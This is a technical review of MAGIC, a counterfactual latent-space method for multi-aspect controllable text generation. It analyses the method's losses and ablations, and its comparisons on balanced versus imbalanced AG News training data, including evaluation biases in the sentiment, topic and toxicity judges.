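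Even with proxies, a latent vector may fail to capture the true confounder. *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation with Deep Latent Variable Models* (Rissanen and Marttinen, 2021) tested the model of Louizos and colleagues on simulated data with known effects. When the confounder was binary but modeled as Gaussian, the estimates didn't converge to the correct effect as the data grew. Hu and Li also pair a Gaussian with binary categories, but they have some true category labels, and their bias scores measure the generated text directly. The simulations therefore mainly undermine any guarantee that the method will work on new data.

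A firmer limit is that some combinations of attributes are rare or missing in the data. Suppose only 5 of 500 reviews of other businesses are positive. Each of those 5 needs a weight of $0.5/0.01 = 50$. If none are positive, the propensity is zero and the weight is undefined. Backdoor adjustment also fails in that case, because there are no examples from which to estimate $p(x \mid a, z)$ for that combination.

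In causal inference, the missing requirement is called *positivity*. *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation* (2024) counts it as violated when a subgroup receives a treatment never or too rarely. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) points out that the effect is non-identifiable if the process that generates the data rules a combination out. In that case, more data from the same process won't help. A neural decoder will still generate text for an unseen combination, but whether that text is right depends on how well the network generalizes.

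FAST can create examples of a missing combination if its first model sometimes writes them correctly. It had trouble with meta-review sentences in which the area chair disagrees with the reviewers, a category with only 24 training examples. Chai and colleagues warn that some attributes don't suit every input. For example, a sentence about the authors' rebuttal is false if there was no rebuttal. Similarly, a model made to write cheerful news about a famine could invent good news.

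### Later causal methods

*CFL* (Madhavan, Garg and colleagues, 2023) uses counterfactuals to keep names of minority groups from counting as toxic. It masks one word in a sentence, replaces it with alternatives from a language model, and measures the average change in the toxicity score. In the paper's example of an insult to a group, replacing "stupid" lowers the score by 0.87, while replacing the group's name lowers it by only 0.04. The language model is then fine-tuned with scores built from these effects. The method still depends on the toxicity classifier, so if the classifier is biased against a name, the method will overestimate that name's effect.

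Current language models can write counterfactuals on request, but in *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos when asked to change only another attribute. To measure how a reward model responds to sentiment, they therefore rewrite each text twice, first to the opposite sentiment and then back. Both rewrites have the typos corrected, so comparing them cancels the effect of the corrections. This works only if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. If making a text positive also shifted its topic towards restaurants, and making it negative shifted it away, the error would remain.

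Confounding also affects steering vectors for large language models. In a toy experiment in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), planting an irrelevant topic in the training data weakened ordinary steering by 46%, but only by 12% when the vector was restricted to directions that vary with the target concept and not within the other classes. Liu and colleagues apply counterfactual augmentation to the latent space, adding vectors for under-represented attribute combinations instead of writing new texts.

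## MAGIC: balancing the latent space with counterfactual vectors

MAGIC, by Liu and colleagues, starts from the latent space that Gu and colleagues built for their search. It keeps the BERT encoder, the frozen GPT-2 medium, the network that turns vectors into prefixes, and the search. It adds a way to split a news article's vector into a part for topic and a part for sentiment. MAGIC can then replace the sentiment part of a negative business article with one from a positive article. The result is a *counterfactual vector*, which represents a positive business article that nobody wrote.

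### What counts as imbalance

The definition starts with the sentences that have one particular label, such as business, and divides them by an attribute they express without a label, such as sentiment. Let $I_{a,b}$ be the training sentences labeled $a$ that also express $b$, and let $\bar b$ be the opposite of $b$. Liu and colleagues call the correlation imbalanced when

$$|I_{a,b}| \gg |I_{a,\bar b}|$$

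They set no threshold for "far more". The imbalance in their training set is fairly mild, with 70% of the articles on each topic being negative (1,750 out of 2,500).

The definition looks at one labeled attribute at a time, so it describes skew and not dependence between attributes. Here every topic has the same skew. Such a corpus can still distort MAGIC's latent space, because the news is then more negative than the film reviews, half of which are positive.

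AG News has no sentiment labels, so MAGIC needs a classifier to supply them. Liu and colleagues trained one on 100,000 Yelp sentences, and it reached an F1 score of 97.1 on other Yelp sentences. It is probably less reliable on news, where many articles express no sentiment. When Liu and colleagues measured the sentiment of AG News with an existing classifier, they had to select neutral articles by hand and flatten the classifier's scores until those articles scored near 0.5. For world news, this meant dividing the raw scores by 6.5, which lowers a confidence of 99% to 67%.

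The classifier that scores the finished texts has the same architecture (DeBERTa, a relative of BERT) and also learned sentiment from Yelp. MAGIC may therefore learn, in part, to produce text that a Yelp-trained classifier labels positive. Shared errors would raise its sentiment scores without making the text more positive to a reader.

### Two factors in one vector

Two small networks read the encoder's output for an article $x_i$. One produces a *topic factor* $h_i^{a}$, the other a *sentiment factor* $h_i^{b}$, and the article's latent vector is their sum:

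$$Z_i = h_i^{a} + h_i^{b}$$

*Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes control as a shift within an ideal space where sentiment, safety and other attributes occupy separate dimensions. Writing a vector $Z_i$ as a sum of factors doesn't produce that separation, because any amount of negativity could move from the sentiment factor to the topic factor without changing $Z_i$. Three additional losses determine what each factor contains.

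The *multi-task loss* requires a classifier to recognize each attribute from its own factor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{mul} = -\sum_i \bigl[\log p(a_i \mid h_i^{a}) + \log p(b_i \mid h_i^{b})\bigr]$$

This prevents a factor from being empty, but it doesn't stop the topic factor from also containing sentiment, or the sentiment factor from also containing topic.

The other two are *intervention losses*, because they swap a factor and check the result. One of them, here called the *reconstruction loss under a swap*, keeps topic out of the sentiment factor. Suppose $x_i$ is a negative business article. MAGIC samples an article $x_j$ with the same sentiment and a different topic, such as a report of a lost match, and combines its sentiment factor with the topic factor of $x_i$. GPT-2 must still be able to recover the business article:

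$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\sum_i \log p_{LM}\bigl(x_i \mid \mathrm{MLP}(h_i^{a} + h_j^{b})\bigr)$$

Any traces of sport in the borrowed factor would make the business article less probable, so training tends to remove them. But the borrowed factor has no details of $x_i$, so the topic factor must supply them all, and an easy way to recover a gloomy article is to store its gloomy tone in the topic factor too.

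The *distance loss under a swap* counteracts this by keeping sentiment out of the topic factor. MAGIC samples an article $x_k$ with the opposite sentiment and forms the counterfactual vector

$$\bar Z_i = h_i^{a} + h_k^{\bar b}$$

The ideal check would be to decode this vector and compare the text with a positive version of $x_i$, but the training data contain no such text. MAGIC instead measures the distance $d$ to $\hat Z_i$, the average vector of real articles with the same topic and the opposite sentiment:

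$$\mathcal{L}_D = \sum_i \max\bigl(d(\bar Z_i, \hat Z_i) - \gamma,\; 0\bigr)$$

The margin $\gamma$ is 0.4. A counterfactual vector within that distance adds nothing to the loss, so the vectors don't all have to collapse onto the average.

This check requires real examples of the rare combination. The average of 750 positive business articles is a reasonable target, but the average of five would be a poor one, and with none $\hat Z_i$ is undefined.

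### From job cuts to good news

This example uses a hypothetical article about a retailer that cuts 4,000 jobs, at a point when training is half finished. In this simplified latent space, the first number measures how much a text is about business and the second measures its sentiment.

| Vector | Business | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Topic factor of the job-cuts article | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Its sentiment factor | 0.0 | −0.7 |
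| The article's own vector (sum) | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Sentiment factor of a cheerful match report | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Counterfactual: job-cuts topic plus match-report sentiment | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average of real positive business articles | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The counterfactual misses the average because the topic factor still contains some of the gloom and the match report's sentiment factor moves it slightly away from business. The distance is $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.54$, which exceeds the margin by 0.14.

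Further training could move the remaining gloom into the sentiment factor, leaving the topic factor at (1, 0) and the sentiment factor at (0, −1). The article's vector is still (1, −1). If the match report's sentiment factor becomes (0, 1), the counterfactual is exactly (1, 1). GPT-2 should turn a prefix made from that point into cheerful business text, though not necessarily about the retailer.

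Training might also stop earlier. If the factor from the match report is clean, a topic factor of (1, −0.3) gives a counterfactual at (1, 0.7). The distance is then 0.3, which is within the margin, so the loss no longer removes the remaining gloom.

Adding factors also treats positivity as much the same in every topic. A match report is usually cheerful because of a win, which doesn't translate directly into good news about a retailer. The comparison with real positive business articles helps, but MAGIC can use it only to adjust networks shared by all four topics.

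### Using the vectors in training

MAGIC first balances the data by resampling. For each news article it draws during training, it also draws one on the same topic with the opposite sentiment. In the 70:30 dataset, each positive article then appears 2.3 times as often as each negative one. This gives the two sentiments equal weight but adds no new articles to the 750 positive ones.

The counterfactual vectors enter two losses that Gu and colleagues had used to shape the original space. The classification loss now requires the topic to be recognizable from both versions of an article:

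$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\sum_i \log \bigl[p(a_i \mid Z_i)\, p(a_i \mid \bar Z_i)\bigr]$$

A classifier that treated negative sentiment as a sign of a business topic would do badly on the second factor in the brackets, where the sentiment is reversed.

When MAGIC computes the news average for the aspect-gap loss, it replaces each news vector $Z_i$ with $(Z_i + \bar Z_i)/2$, the midpoint between the vector and its counterfactual. If negative counts as −1 and positive as +1, the 70:30 news articles average −0.4 and the reviews average 0. The original loss would penalize this real difference in sentiment. The counterfactuals average +0.4, which brings the news average to 0, so the loss can act on differences in style instead.

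Resampling alone would also bring the news average to 0. So if counterfactual vectors improve on resampling, it is probably because they add variety by pairing the topic content of 1,750 negative business articles with positive sentiment.

### Adding vectors before the search

When a user asks for a combination, MAGIC creates more vectors for it before searching. For positive business news, it combines topic factors from business articles with sentiment factors from positive articles. If each of the 1,750 negative business articles produced one such vector, the search would have 2,500 vectors for the combination instead of 750. The search then runs as before.

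The weights still require tuning. Liu and colleagues fixed the non-toxicity weight at 1, then tried three sentiment weights and topic weights from 2 to 10.5 in steps of 1.5. They repeated this for every combination. They tuned the search system and PriorControl the same way, which makes those comparisons fairer. But they mention no separate prompts for tuning, so they may have tuned the weights on the test, as with the original search.

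### Which parts do the work

Liu and colleagues removed parts of MAGIC one at a time and repeated the eight-combination test with the 70:30 data. The third row of the table shows the results without either balancing strategy.

| Version | Average | Sentiment | Topic | Non-toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MAGIC | 92.6 | 94.5 | 88.5 | 94.7 |
| No counterfactual vectors in training | 90.5 | 91.5 | 86.1 | 94.1 |
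| No counterfactual vectors in training, no resampling | 88.5 | 88.9 | 83.1 | 93.7 |
| No classification loss | 85.9 | 89.0 | 76.5 | 92.1 |
| No aspect-gap loss | 88.6 | 90.6 | 81.0 | 94.3 |
| No multi-task loss | 91.3 | 91.7 | 86.5 | 95.6 |
| No reconstruction loss under a swap | 84.6 | 79.1 | 80.7 | 94.1 |
| No distance loss under a swap | 83.0 | 81.1 | 75.5 | 92.5 |
| No added vectors at generation | 86.9 | 85.8 | 79.1 | 95.8 |
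| Equal numbers of vectors for all combinations at generation | 87.8 | 86.9 | 82.5 | 93.9 |

Using counterfactual vectors in training adds 2.1 points, and resampling adds another 2.0. Adding the vectors at generation contributes 5.7 points. Only 0.9 of those points come from making the numbers of vectors equal, and the other 4.8 come from filling the space with vectors for the requested combination. The largest single gain from counterfactuals therefore comes from deliberately unbalancing the latent space in favor of the target. Liu and colleagues intend this, because they think a strong correlation helps whenever it matches the request, and MAGIC creates a correlation that does.

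Removing either intervention loss lowers the average more than leaving out the added vectors. Badly separated factors produce misleading vectors, which enter both the training losses and the search, and this seems to be worse than having no extra vectors. Removing the multi-task loss lowers the average much less, by 1.3 points, which could be noise because each version has only one reported result.

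The classification loss also matters less than it did in the original latent space, where removing it lowered the average to 62.3. MAGIC's multi-task loss probably has some of the same effect, because it trains classifiers on the factors that make up each vector.

### How cleanly the factors separate

If the sentiment factor contains no information about topic, replacing it with one from a different topic should leave the topic of the generated text unchanged. Liu and colleagues tested this for every pair of topics. The table gives the topic relevance scores, with a row for each intended topic and a column for each topic the sentiment factor came from.

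| Intended topic | From world | From sport | From business | From technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 90.7 | 89.2 | 74.9 | 86.1 |
| Sport | 97.9 | 98.7 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Business | 84.3 | 84.6 | 87.8 | 86.3 |
| Technology | 98.6 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.5 |

Liu and colleagues describe the overall decrease as slight, and sport and technology barely change, but world news loses almost 16 points when its sentiment factor comes from a business article. The sentiment factors of business articles apparently still contain some information about the business topic. World news may be especially easy to shift toward business, since reports on trade or oil prices could belong to either category.

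The reverse test keeps the sentiment factor and takes the topic factor from an article with the opposite sentiment. The job-cuts example is one such case, with a positive sentiment factor and the topic factor of a negative article. The last two columns of the next table show the sentiment scores from this test. The topic columns show averages over swaps between different topics.

| Version | World | Sport | Business | Technology | Positive | Negative |
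|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MAGIC, no swap | 90.7 | 98.7 | 87.8 | 99.5 | 67.5 | 99.4 |
| Full MAGIC | 83.4 | 98.0 | 85.1 | 99.1 | 60.6 | 98.8 |
| No multi-task loss | 82.4 | 94.1 | 83.3 | 97.5 | 49.4 | 94.9 |
| No reconstruction loss under a swap | 79.1 | 86.0 | 68.1 | 96.7 | 39.9 | 88.0 |
| No distance loss under a swap | 82.5 | 97.5 | 84.8 | 99.2 | 20.7 | 53.9 |

Turning a negative article positive is much harder than the reverse, with scores of 60.6 and 98.8. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to the shortage of positive articles in training. But most of the shortfall exists before any swap. When both factors come from the same positive article, the generated text still scores only 67.5 for positive sentiment, and swapping lowers the score by another 6.9 points. They blame the low starting point on GPT-2, which acquired a bias towards negative text in its original training.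 Balancing the latent space can't remove a bias in the base model, but the search and its weights can compensate for it. In the full generation test, the four positive combinations average 89.8 for sentiment.

The last row supports the concern that the topic factor carries negative sentiment. Without the distance loss, the topic scores are almost the same as in the full system, but the positive score falls to 20.7 and the negative score to 53.9. Replacing the sentiment factor has little effect in this case because the topic factor largely determines the sentiment.

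However, these comparisons are flawed because they include unswapped scores only for the full system. A version without one of the losses may also produce worse text when nothing has been swapped, in which case mixed-up factors cause only part of its drop.

Separating the factors also seems to reduce fluency. On balanced data, MAGIC's perplexity is 55.3, nearly twice the 28.4 of the search system it builds on. Liu and colleagues suggest that their module draws similar vectors within one aspect together, which moves the aspects further apart. The aspect-gap loss was meant to close this gap between reviews and news. One of MAGIC's samples for positive technology news begins with a television network and ends by praising a film's acting and cinematography.

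### Limits and later use

Liu and colleagues name three limits. Like the original search, MAGIC needs a lot of training data. It depends on an extra classifier to supply missing sentiment labels, and errors in those labels carry over into the factors. They tested it only with GPT-2 medium, to keep the comparison with older systems fair, and leave larger models and the correlations a model learns in its original training to future work.

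They also don't report how often one text has all three attributes. If the average scores are percentages of texts, the joint success rate is between 77.7% and 88.5%. The joint rate can be far below the average in practice. Lorandi and Belz retested PriorControl, the closest relative of MAGIC in their comparison, on four sets of prompts. It averaged 75.2 for sentiment and topic, but only 53.9% of its texts had both right. The search system of Gu and colleagues got sentiment right in 50.1% of texts, topic in 24.9%, and both in 12.5%. Those are the rates expected from guessing, so the published code, which Lorandi and Belz ran without modification, probably ignored the requested attributes. They did not test MAGIC, which did not yet exist when they chose their systems in September 2023.

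Later work on larger models has adopted MAGIC's diagnosis more than its method. *Towards Lightweight, Adaptive and Attribute-Aware Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* excludes MAGIC from its experiments on the grounds that such systems continue a given opening and can't follow instructions. It keeps the aspect-gap loss but not the counterfactual vectors. It applies the loss to the last layer of models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and uses it to train several small add-on modules. On texts that needed both the right sentiment and the right topic, accuracy with Qwen2-7B rose from 62.4% to 77.2%, compared with 75.6% for ordinary training of all the weights. On Llama-3.1-70B, however, a single standard add-on module did better (74.8% versus 73.2%).

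Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Lightweight Multi Aspect Controlled Text Generation Solution For Large Language Models*, cite MAGIC for the problem of correlated attributes but consider added structures like its latent space too resource-intensive for large models. They change the training texts instead. GPT-3.5 labels each text for the other aspects, and they keep a label only if three attempts agree. GPT-3.5 also replaces broad labels with specific ones, such as "disappointed" for "negative", and rewrites texts from one dataset to express an attribute from another, for example by turning a film review into a text about business.

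Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-3B on the result and evaluated it with the eight-combination test, including the opening words in the instruction. The same test can therefore be used for both MAGIC and an instruction-following model, although they didn't run MAGIC for comparison.

| Training data for Qwen-2.5-3B | All three right | Sentiment | Topic | Non-toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
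| Original datasets | 22.1% | 98.9% | 41.9% | 51.4% |
| With all additions | 47.6% | 77.8% | 71.1% | 82.8% |
| With additions except rewritten texts | 29.7% | 93.3% | 55.6% | 59.7% |

Rewriting contributes the most. Like MAGIC's swaps, it supplies attribute combinations that the original data lack, but as readable text that any model can train on. The gain came with weaker sentiment control, and more than half of the texts still missed at least one attribute.

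Zhang and colleagues also measured mutual information, which is zero when one attribute of a text reveals nothing about another. Their instructions covered every combination equally often, so zero was the ideal. Mutual information fell from 0.173 to 0.042 between sentiment and topic, but only from 0.331 to 0.231 between sentiment and toxicity. Because GPT-3.5 avoids writing harmful text, they could not use it to produce toxic versions of existing texts, which left fewer counterexamples to the link between negative and toxic wording.

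## Balanced and imbalanced training sets compared

Liu and colleagues tested MAGIC against eight other systems on two versions of the training data. The prompts and the eight target combinations stay the same and only the mix of news articles changes, so the comparison tests the effect of uneven data. In the imbalanced version, each topic has seven negative articles for every three positive ones. The balanced version is the sample Gu and colleagues drew in 2022, with equal numbers of texts for each labeled attribute.

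Mix&Match, one of the eight baselines, starts from a finished draft (here one written by PPLM), then repeatedly masks and replaces words, using classifiers to evaluate the changes. "Latent search" in the tables is the system of Gu and colleagues. The scores are the usual averages over the three aspects, with standard deviations across the eight combinations.

| System | Balanced | Imbalanced | Change | Standard deviation |
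|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 71.0 | 70.7 | −0.3 | 21.4 → 24.9 |
| GeDi | 81.4 | 82.3 | +0.9 | 14.7 → 18.6 |
| Mix&Match | 79.7 | 77.7 | −2.0 | 21.8 → 22.7 |
| Tailor | 78.1 | 76.9 | −1.2 | 22.6 → 24.9 |
| LatentOps | 85.5 | 82.8 | −2.7 | 14.4 → 16.2 |
| Latent search | 87.4 | 83.8 | −3.6 | 10.9 → 20.7 |
| MacLaSa | 88.2 | 84.7 | −3.5 | 10.7 → 13.9 |
| PriorControl | 92.2 | 86.2 | −6.0 | 8.6 → 13.6 |
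| MAGIC | 92.9 | 92.6 | −0.3 | 8.5 → 9.1 |

The average loss is only 2.1 points. With 1,400 texts per system, chance could move one of these differences by roughly 1.6 points either way, so PPLM, GeDi, Tailor and MAGIC may not have changed at all. But MAGIC's lead over PriorControl grows from 0.7 points to 6.4. The standard deviation rises in all nine rows, which suggests that some individual combinations changed more than the averages did.

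### What the averages hide

In the next table, the sentiment columns show scores averaged over the four topics. The business columns show topic relevance for text that also had to be positive or negative.

| System | Positive sentiment | Negative sentiment | Business, if positive | Business, if negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 42.1 → 37.0 | 87.4 → 90.1 | 48.3 → 39.2 | 61.5 → 62.8 |
| GeDi | 61.0 → 52.4 | 91.1 → 94.6 | 54.3 → 52.6 | 75.7 → 83.9 |
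| Mix&Match | 49.8 → 46.9 | 97.2 → 98.2 | 55.8 → 47.1 | 66.6 → 69.3 |
| Tailor | 38.5 → 38.3 | 90.7 → 96.7 | 65.4 → 44.6 | 76.6 → 70.2 |
| LatentOps | 66.4 → 59.9 | 86.1 → 96.3 | 85.2 → 64.6 | 98.7 → 88.7 |
| Latent search | 88.1 → 87.5 | 85.3 → 95.1 | 91.7 → 49.4 | 96.7 → 79.2 |
| MacLaSa | 78.5 → 69.8 | 91.5 → 95.0 | 85.7 → 73.7 | 84.7 → 84.2 |
| PriorControl | 86.6 → 80.8 | 98.4 → 95.4 | 73.1 → 42.1 | 96.9 → 71.6 |
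| MAGIC | 90.9 → 89.8 | 97.5 → 99.3 | 68.0 → 64.8 | 91.5 → 93.4 |

(For latent search on negative business, Liu and colleagues print 67.7, which repeats the figure for sport just above it. Their averages and standard deviation fit only 79.2.)

Every system got worse at positive sentiment, and all but PriorControl got better at negative sentiment. The mean changes are −4.4 and +3.9 points, so they nearly cancel out in the overall figure.

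The overall average can be misleading, since GeDi's rose even though it lost 8.6 points on positive sentiment. Almost all of its gain in topic relevance came from science and technology, where its score rose from 80.1 to 99.9 in negative texts and from 90.2 to 99.1 in positive ones. The 7:3 split doesn't obviously explain this, since science articles have the same split as all the others.

Business relevance in positive texts fell for all nine systems, by 16.6 points on average. It fell most for latent search (42.3 points) and PriorControl (31.0). Both systems also got much worse at negative business news, by 17.5 and 25.3 points, even though the imbalanced set has plenty of it. The shortage of positive business articles therefore probably doesn't explain the whole drop. For PriorControl, most of the damage seems to affect business news in general.

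A shortage of positive articles alone doesn't explain the results for the other topics either. In positive texts, topic relevance fell by an average of 12.2 points for sport, 6.0 for world news and 0.7 for science, although 30% of the articles on each topic are positive.

MAGIC's score on positive business news was only 3.2 points lower with the imbalanced data than with the balanced data, but its balanced score of 68.0 ranked only fifth among the nine systems. Even on the imbalanced data, MacLaSa's positive texts scored higher for business than MAGIC's (73.7 to 64.8), although they scored much lower for sentiment.

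### Rows copied from earlier papers

Five of the nine balanced rows exactly match results in older publications. The rows for PPLM, GeDi, Mix&Match and latent search have the same averages, standard deviations, perplexity and distinctness that Gu and colleagues published in 2022. PriorControl's row matches the row for its optimized version in *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space*. Liu and colleagues almost certainly copied these figures, because text generation involves random choices and a new run would not reproduce all of them.

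Liu and colleagues apparently ran LatentOps themselves rather than copying the available score, since their balanced figure is 85.5 and the PriorControl paper had reported 81.6. They describe retraining GeDi, LatentOps, MacLaSa and Tailor on their own datasets. For GeDi, this must refer to the imbalanced run.

For five systems, then, the measured effect of imbalance is the difference between one team's run and a later run by another team. The runs could also differ in training details, random seeds and tuning. The two largest collapses on business news both occur in these five systems.

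The general direction is the same without them. Among the four systems with new balanced results, business relevance in positive texts fell by 20.8 points for Tailor, 20.6 for LatentOps, 12.0 for MacLaSa and 3.2 for MAGIC. With 175 texts per combination, a drop of about 10 points is unlikely to be due to chance, so the drops for Tailor, LatentOps and MacLaSa probably reflect a real difference between the training sets.

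### What human raters saw

Liu and colleagues also collected human ratings from 1 to 5 for texts from GeDi, PriorControl and MAGIC, for both versions of the data.

| System | Sentiment | Topic | Non-toxicity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 2.91 → 2.75 | 3.26 → 3.05 | 4.01 → 4.00 | 2.88 → 2.67 |
| PriorControl | 3.89 → 3.21 | 3.57 → 3.15 | 4.00 → 3.97 | 3.61 → 3.65 |
| MAGIC | 3.90 → 3.89 | 3.55 → 3.50 | 4.08 → 4.02 | 3.58 → 3.60 |

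These ratings are new. GeDi received 3.26 for topic on the balanced data, whereas Gu and colleagues' raters gave it 2.72 in 2022. The human comparison therefore avoids at least part of the copying problem, and it supports the main finding. PriorControl matched MAGIC on the balanced data but scored well below it on the imbalanced data, while MAGIC's scores hardly changed.

The raters also disagreed with the only increase in the first table, GeDi's 4-point gain in automatic topic score after training on imbalanced data. They found the texts slightly less on topic, and also less fluent, even though GeDi's perplexity had improved from 116.6 to 92.2.

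The human ratings may not be reliable. Liu and colleagues don't report how many texts the evaluators read, and the evaluators' agreement was 0.38 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also published no human scores for each combination of attributes, so it is unclear whether people would also see the collapse on positive business news.

### What the 7:3 split changes

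Every topic in the imbalanced set has the same 7:3 split, so sentiment is skewed but independent of topic. The experiment can therefore show the effect of scarce positive news, but not the effect of a correlation between topic and sentiment, such as business news being more negative than sport.

The "balanced" set may well have that second problem, since only its labeled attributes are balanced. Nobody has published a count of negative articles in the sample. A hypothetical count shows why it matters:

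| Topic | "Balanced" set: negative / positive | 7:3 set: negative / positive |
|---|---|---|
| World | 2,000 / 500 | 1,750 / 750 |
| Sport | 1,000 / 1,500 | 1,750 / 750 |
| Business | 2,000 / 500 | 1,750 / 750 |
| Science and technology | 1,000 / 1,500 | 1,750 / 750 |

With these numbers, switching to the imbalanced set would add 250 positive business articles, halve the number of positive sport articles, and remove all dependence between topic and sentiment. These changes could plausibly raise the score for positive business news. The scores fell instead, so the real sample may have had more than 750 positive business articles, or something other than the counts may have changed between the runs.

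### Tuning on the test and judging with Yelp

Liu and colleagues tried 18 weight settings per attribute combination for latent search, PriorControl and MAGIC, possibly on the test prompts. Even if all 18 were equally good, picking the highest score on 175 texts would add about 3 points by chance. PPLM, GeDi and the other methods without this weight search would get no comparable boost.

The search also makes the copied rows harder to compare. Lorandi and Belz list the weights published with the code for latent search, and three of the eight settings fall outside the later grid. For positive world news, for example, the topic weight was 12, but the grid stops at 10.5. The original weights for business are within the grid's range, so a narrower search is unlikely to explain the collapse there.

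Unlike most of the other systems, MAGIC also had classifier labels identifying which news articles were positive. Some of its advantage may come from those labels rather than from its counterfactual vectors.

The sentiment judge, like MAGIC's own classifier, was trained on Yelp. When Lorandi and Belz tested the judge on Yelp reviews, its precision was 98.0% and its recall was 72.9%. If they measured the positive class, as is usual, the judge labels 27% of positive reviews negative but only about 1.5% of negative reviews positive. That alone would lower the scores for positive text. Some systems still reach 99% on positive combinations, so the judge evidently labels strong praise correctly and probably fails on milder texts.

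Such a bias can change which system looks better. When Lorandi and Belz used GeDi to control sentiment alone, the Yelp classifier found the right sentiment in only 81.0% of the texts, while two other classifiers found it in 95.0% and 97.6%. PriorControl scored between 92% and 93% with all three, so it ranks well ahead of GeDi under the Yelp classifier but behind it under the other two.

According to Lorandi and Belz, the topic judge consists of four yes-or-no classifiers, and the published evaluation code appears to use only the one for the requested topic. A report on oil prices can therefore count as business when the target is business and as world news when the target is world. A film review can count as several topics or none.

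### ChatGPT and cheerful world news

Liu and colleagues also compared MAGIC with a 2023 version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo). They asked ChatGPT for a 50-word sentence that began with the prompt's opening words and had the right topic, sentiment and non-toxic wording. The instruction included three training examples of each attribute. ChatGPT averaged 92.5, almost the same as MAGIC's 92.6 on the imbalanced data. It did better on sentiment (97.4 versus 94.5) and worse on topic (83.5 versus 88.5), and its text had a much lower perplexity (18.7 versus 43.4).

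The table gives topic relevance for each combination.

| Topic | ChatGPT, negative | ChatGPT, positive | MAGIC, negative | MAGIC, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 67.2 | 54.6 | 95.9 | 69.7 |
| Sport | 96.3 | 94.9 | 98.3 | 97.1 |
| Business | 86.0 | 70.5 | 93.4 | 64.8 |
| Technology | 99.2 | 98.9 | 97.0 | 92.0 |

Liu and colleagues think a few examples were not enough to show ChatGPT what "world" and "business" mean in this dataset. That could explain why world news scores low in general, but it is less convincing as an explanation for the further 12.6-point drop when only the sentiment changes from negative to positive.

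The topic judge might partly explain the lower scores, though nobody has tested this. It was trained on AG News. If most world news there is about war and disaster, grim wording is a useful clue that an article is world news, and a report on a successful peace deal lacks that clue. The judge would then misclassify some positive articles that a reader would accept as world news. This is consistent with the scores, which drop for both systems in exactly the two topics that Gu and colleagues describe as mostly negative.

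The judge's high accuracy doesn't rule this out. Lorandi and Belz found that it picked the right topic for 94.6% of AG News articles when they compared its four outputs. But if a tenth of the world articles were positive, those positive articles would make up only 2.5% of the test set, and a judge could get all of them wrong and still score above 94%.

Another explanation is that ChatGPT received the word "world" with no definition. A cheerful sentence that begins with "The potato" might easily be about cooking around the world, which isn't world news in AG News's sense. Separating the two explanations would require giving the judge positive world news written by journalists and seeing how much of it passes.

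### The toxicity judge is closing

Perspective API, which measures non-toxicity for both versions of the data, is still running in early December 2026 but will close in a few weeks. The service stopped handling requests for access and higher quotas in February 2026 and offers no help with moving to a replacement.

The scores were already hard to compare over time. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, criticizes Google for retraining the model without version numbers or a public list of changes. It cites a 2023 case in which researchers used a later version to rescore the prompts of RealToxicityPrompts, a standard toxicity benchmark. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net drop of 49% in toxic prompts. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on another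 benchmark.

This problem could affect the copied rows, because their non-toxicity scores date from 2022 or 2023 and the imbalanced scores are probably newer. A later, more lenient version would raise the imbalanced scores, but they did not shift uniformly. Latent search rose from 90.7 to 94.8, while PriorControl fell from 94.9 to 92.1 and Mix&Match from 95.8 to 91.8. The rise for latent search partly offsets its losses on the other attributes, so its average fell by 3.6 points instead of the 7.4 it would have fallen without non-toxicity.

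The evaluation of non-toxicity is also circular, because Jigsaw both supplied the training comments and runs the API. Hartmann and colleagues point out that when data and a judge have the same origins, agreement between them shows only that both follow the same labeling scheme. They have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million existing texts, which will help people study the service after it closes but not score new generated text.

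### How many texts have both attributes

None of these averages says how often a single text is both positive and about business. Suppose a share $s$ of the texts has the right sentiment and a share $t$ has the right topic. The share with both must lie within these limits:

$$\max(0,\; s + t - 1) \;\le\; \text{both} \;\le\; \min(s, t)$$

After training on the imbalanced data, GeDi scored 54.2 for sentiment and 52.6 for topic on positive business news. The share of texts with both attributes could be anywhere from 6.8%, if the positive and business texts overlapped as little as possible, to 52.6%, if every business text was also positive. The reported scores may be average classifier probabilities rather than percentages of texts, since 175 texts can't produce a figure like 99.9%, but the limits are the same either way.

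| System | Balanced: positive / business | Both | Imbalanced: positive / business | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 40.9 / 48.3 | 0–40.9 | 39.8 / 39.2 | 0–39.2 |
| GeDi | 57.6 / 54.3 | 11.9–54.3 | 54.2 / 52.6 | 6.8–52.6 |
| Mix&Match | 41.5 / 55.8 | 0–41.5 | 40.1 / 47.1 | 0–40.1 |
| Tailor | 30.0 / 65.4 | 0–30.0 | 32.1 / 44.6 | 0–32.1 |
| LatentOps | 52.0 / 85.2 | 37.2–52.0 | 54.0 / 64.6 | 18.6–54.0 |
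| Latent search | 87.6 / 91.7 | 79.3–87.6 | 53.1 / 49.4 | 2.5–49.4 |
| MacLaSa | 50.1 / 85.7 | 35.8–50.1 | 67.7 / 73.7 | 41.4–67.7 |
| PriorControl | 74.2 / 73.1 | 47.3–73.1 | 76.4 / 42.1 | 18.5–42.1 |
| MAGIC | 84.0 / 68.0 | 52.0–68.0 | 86.9 / 64.8 | 51.7–64.8 |

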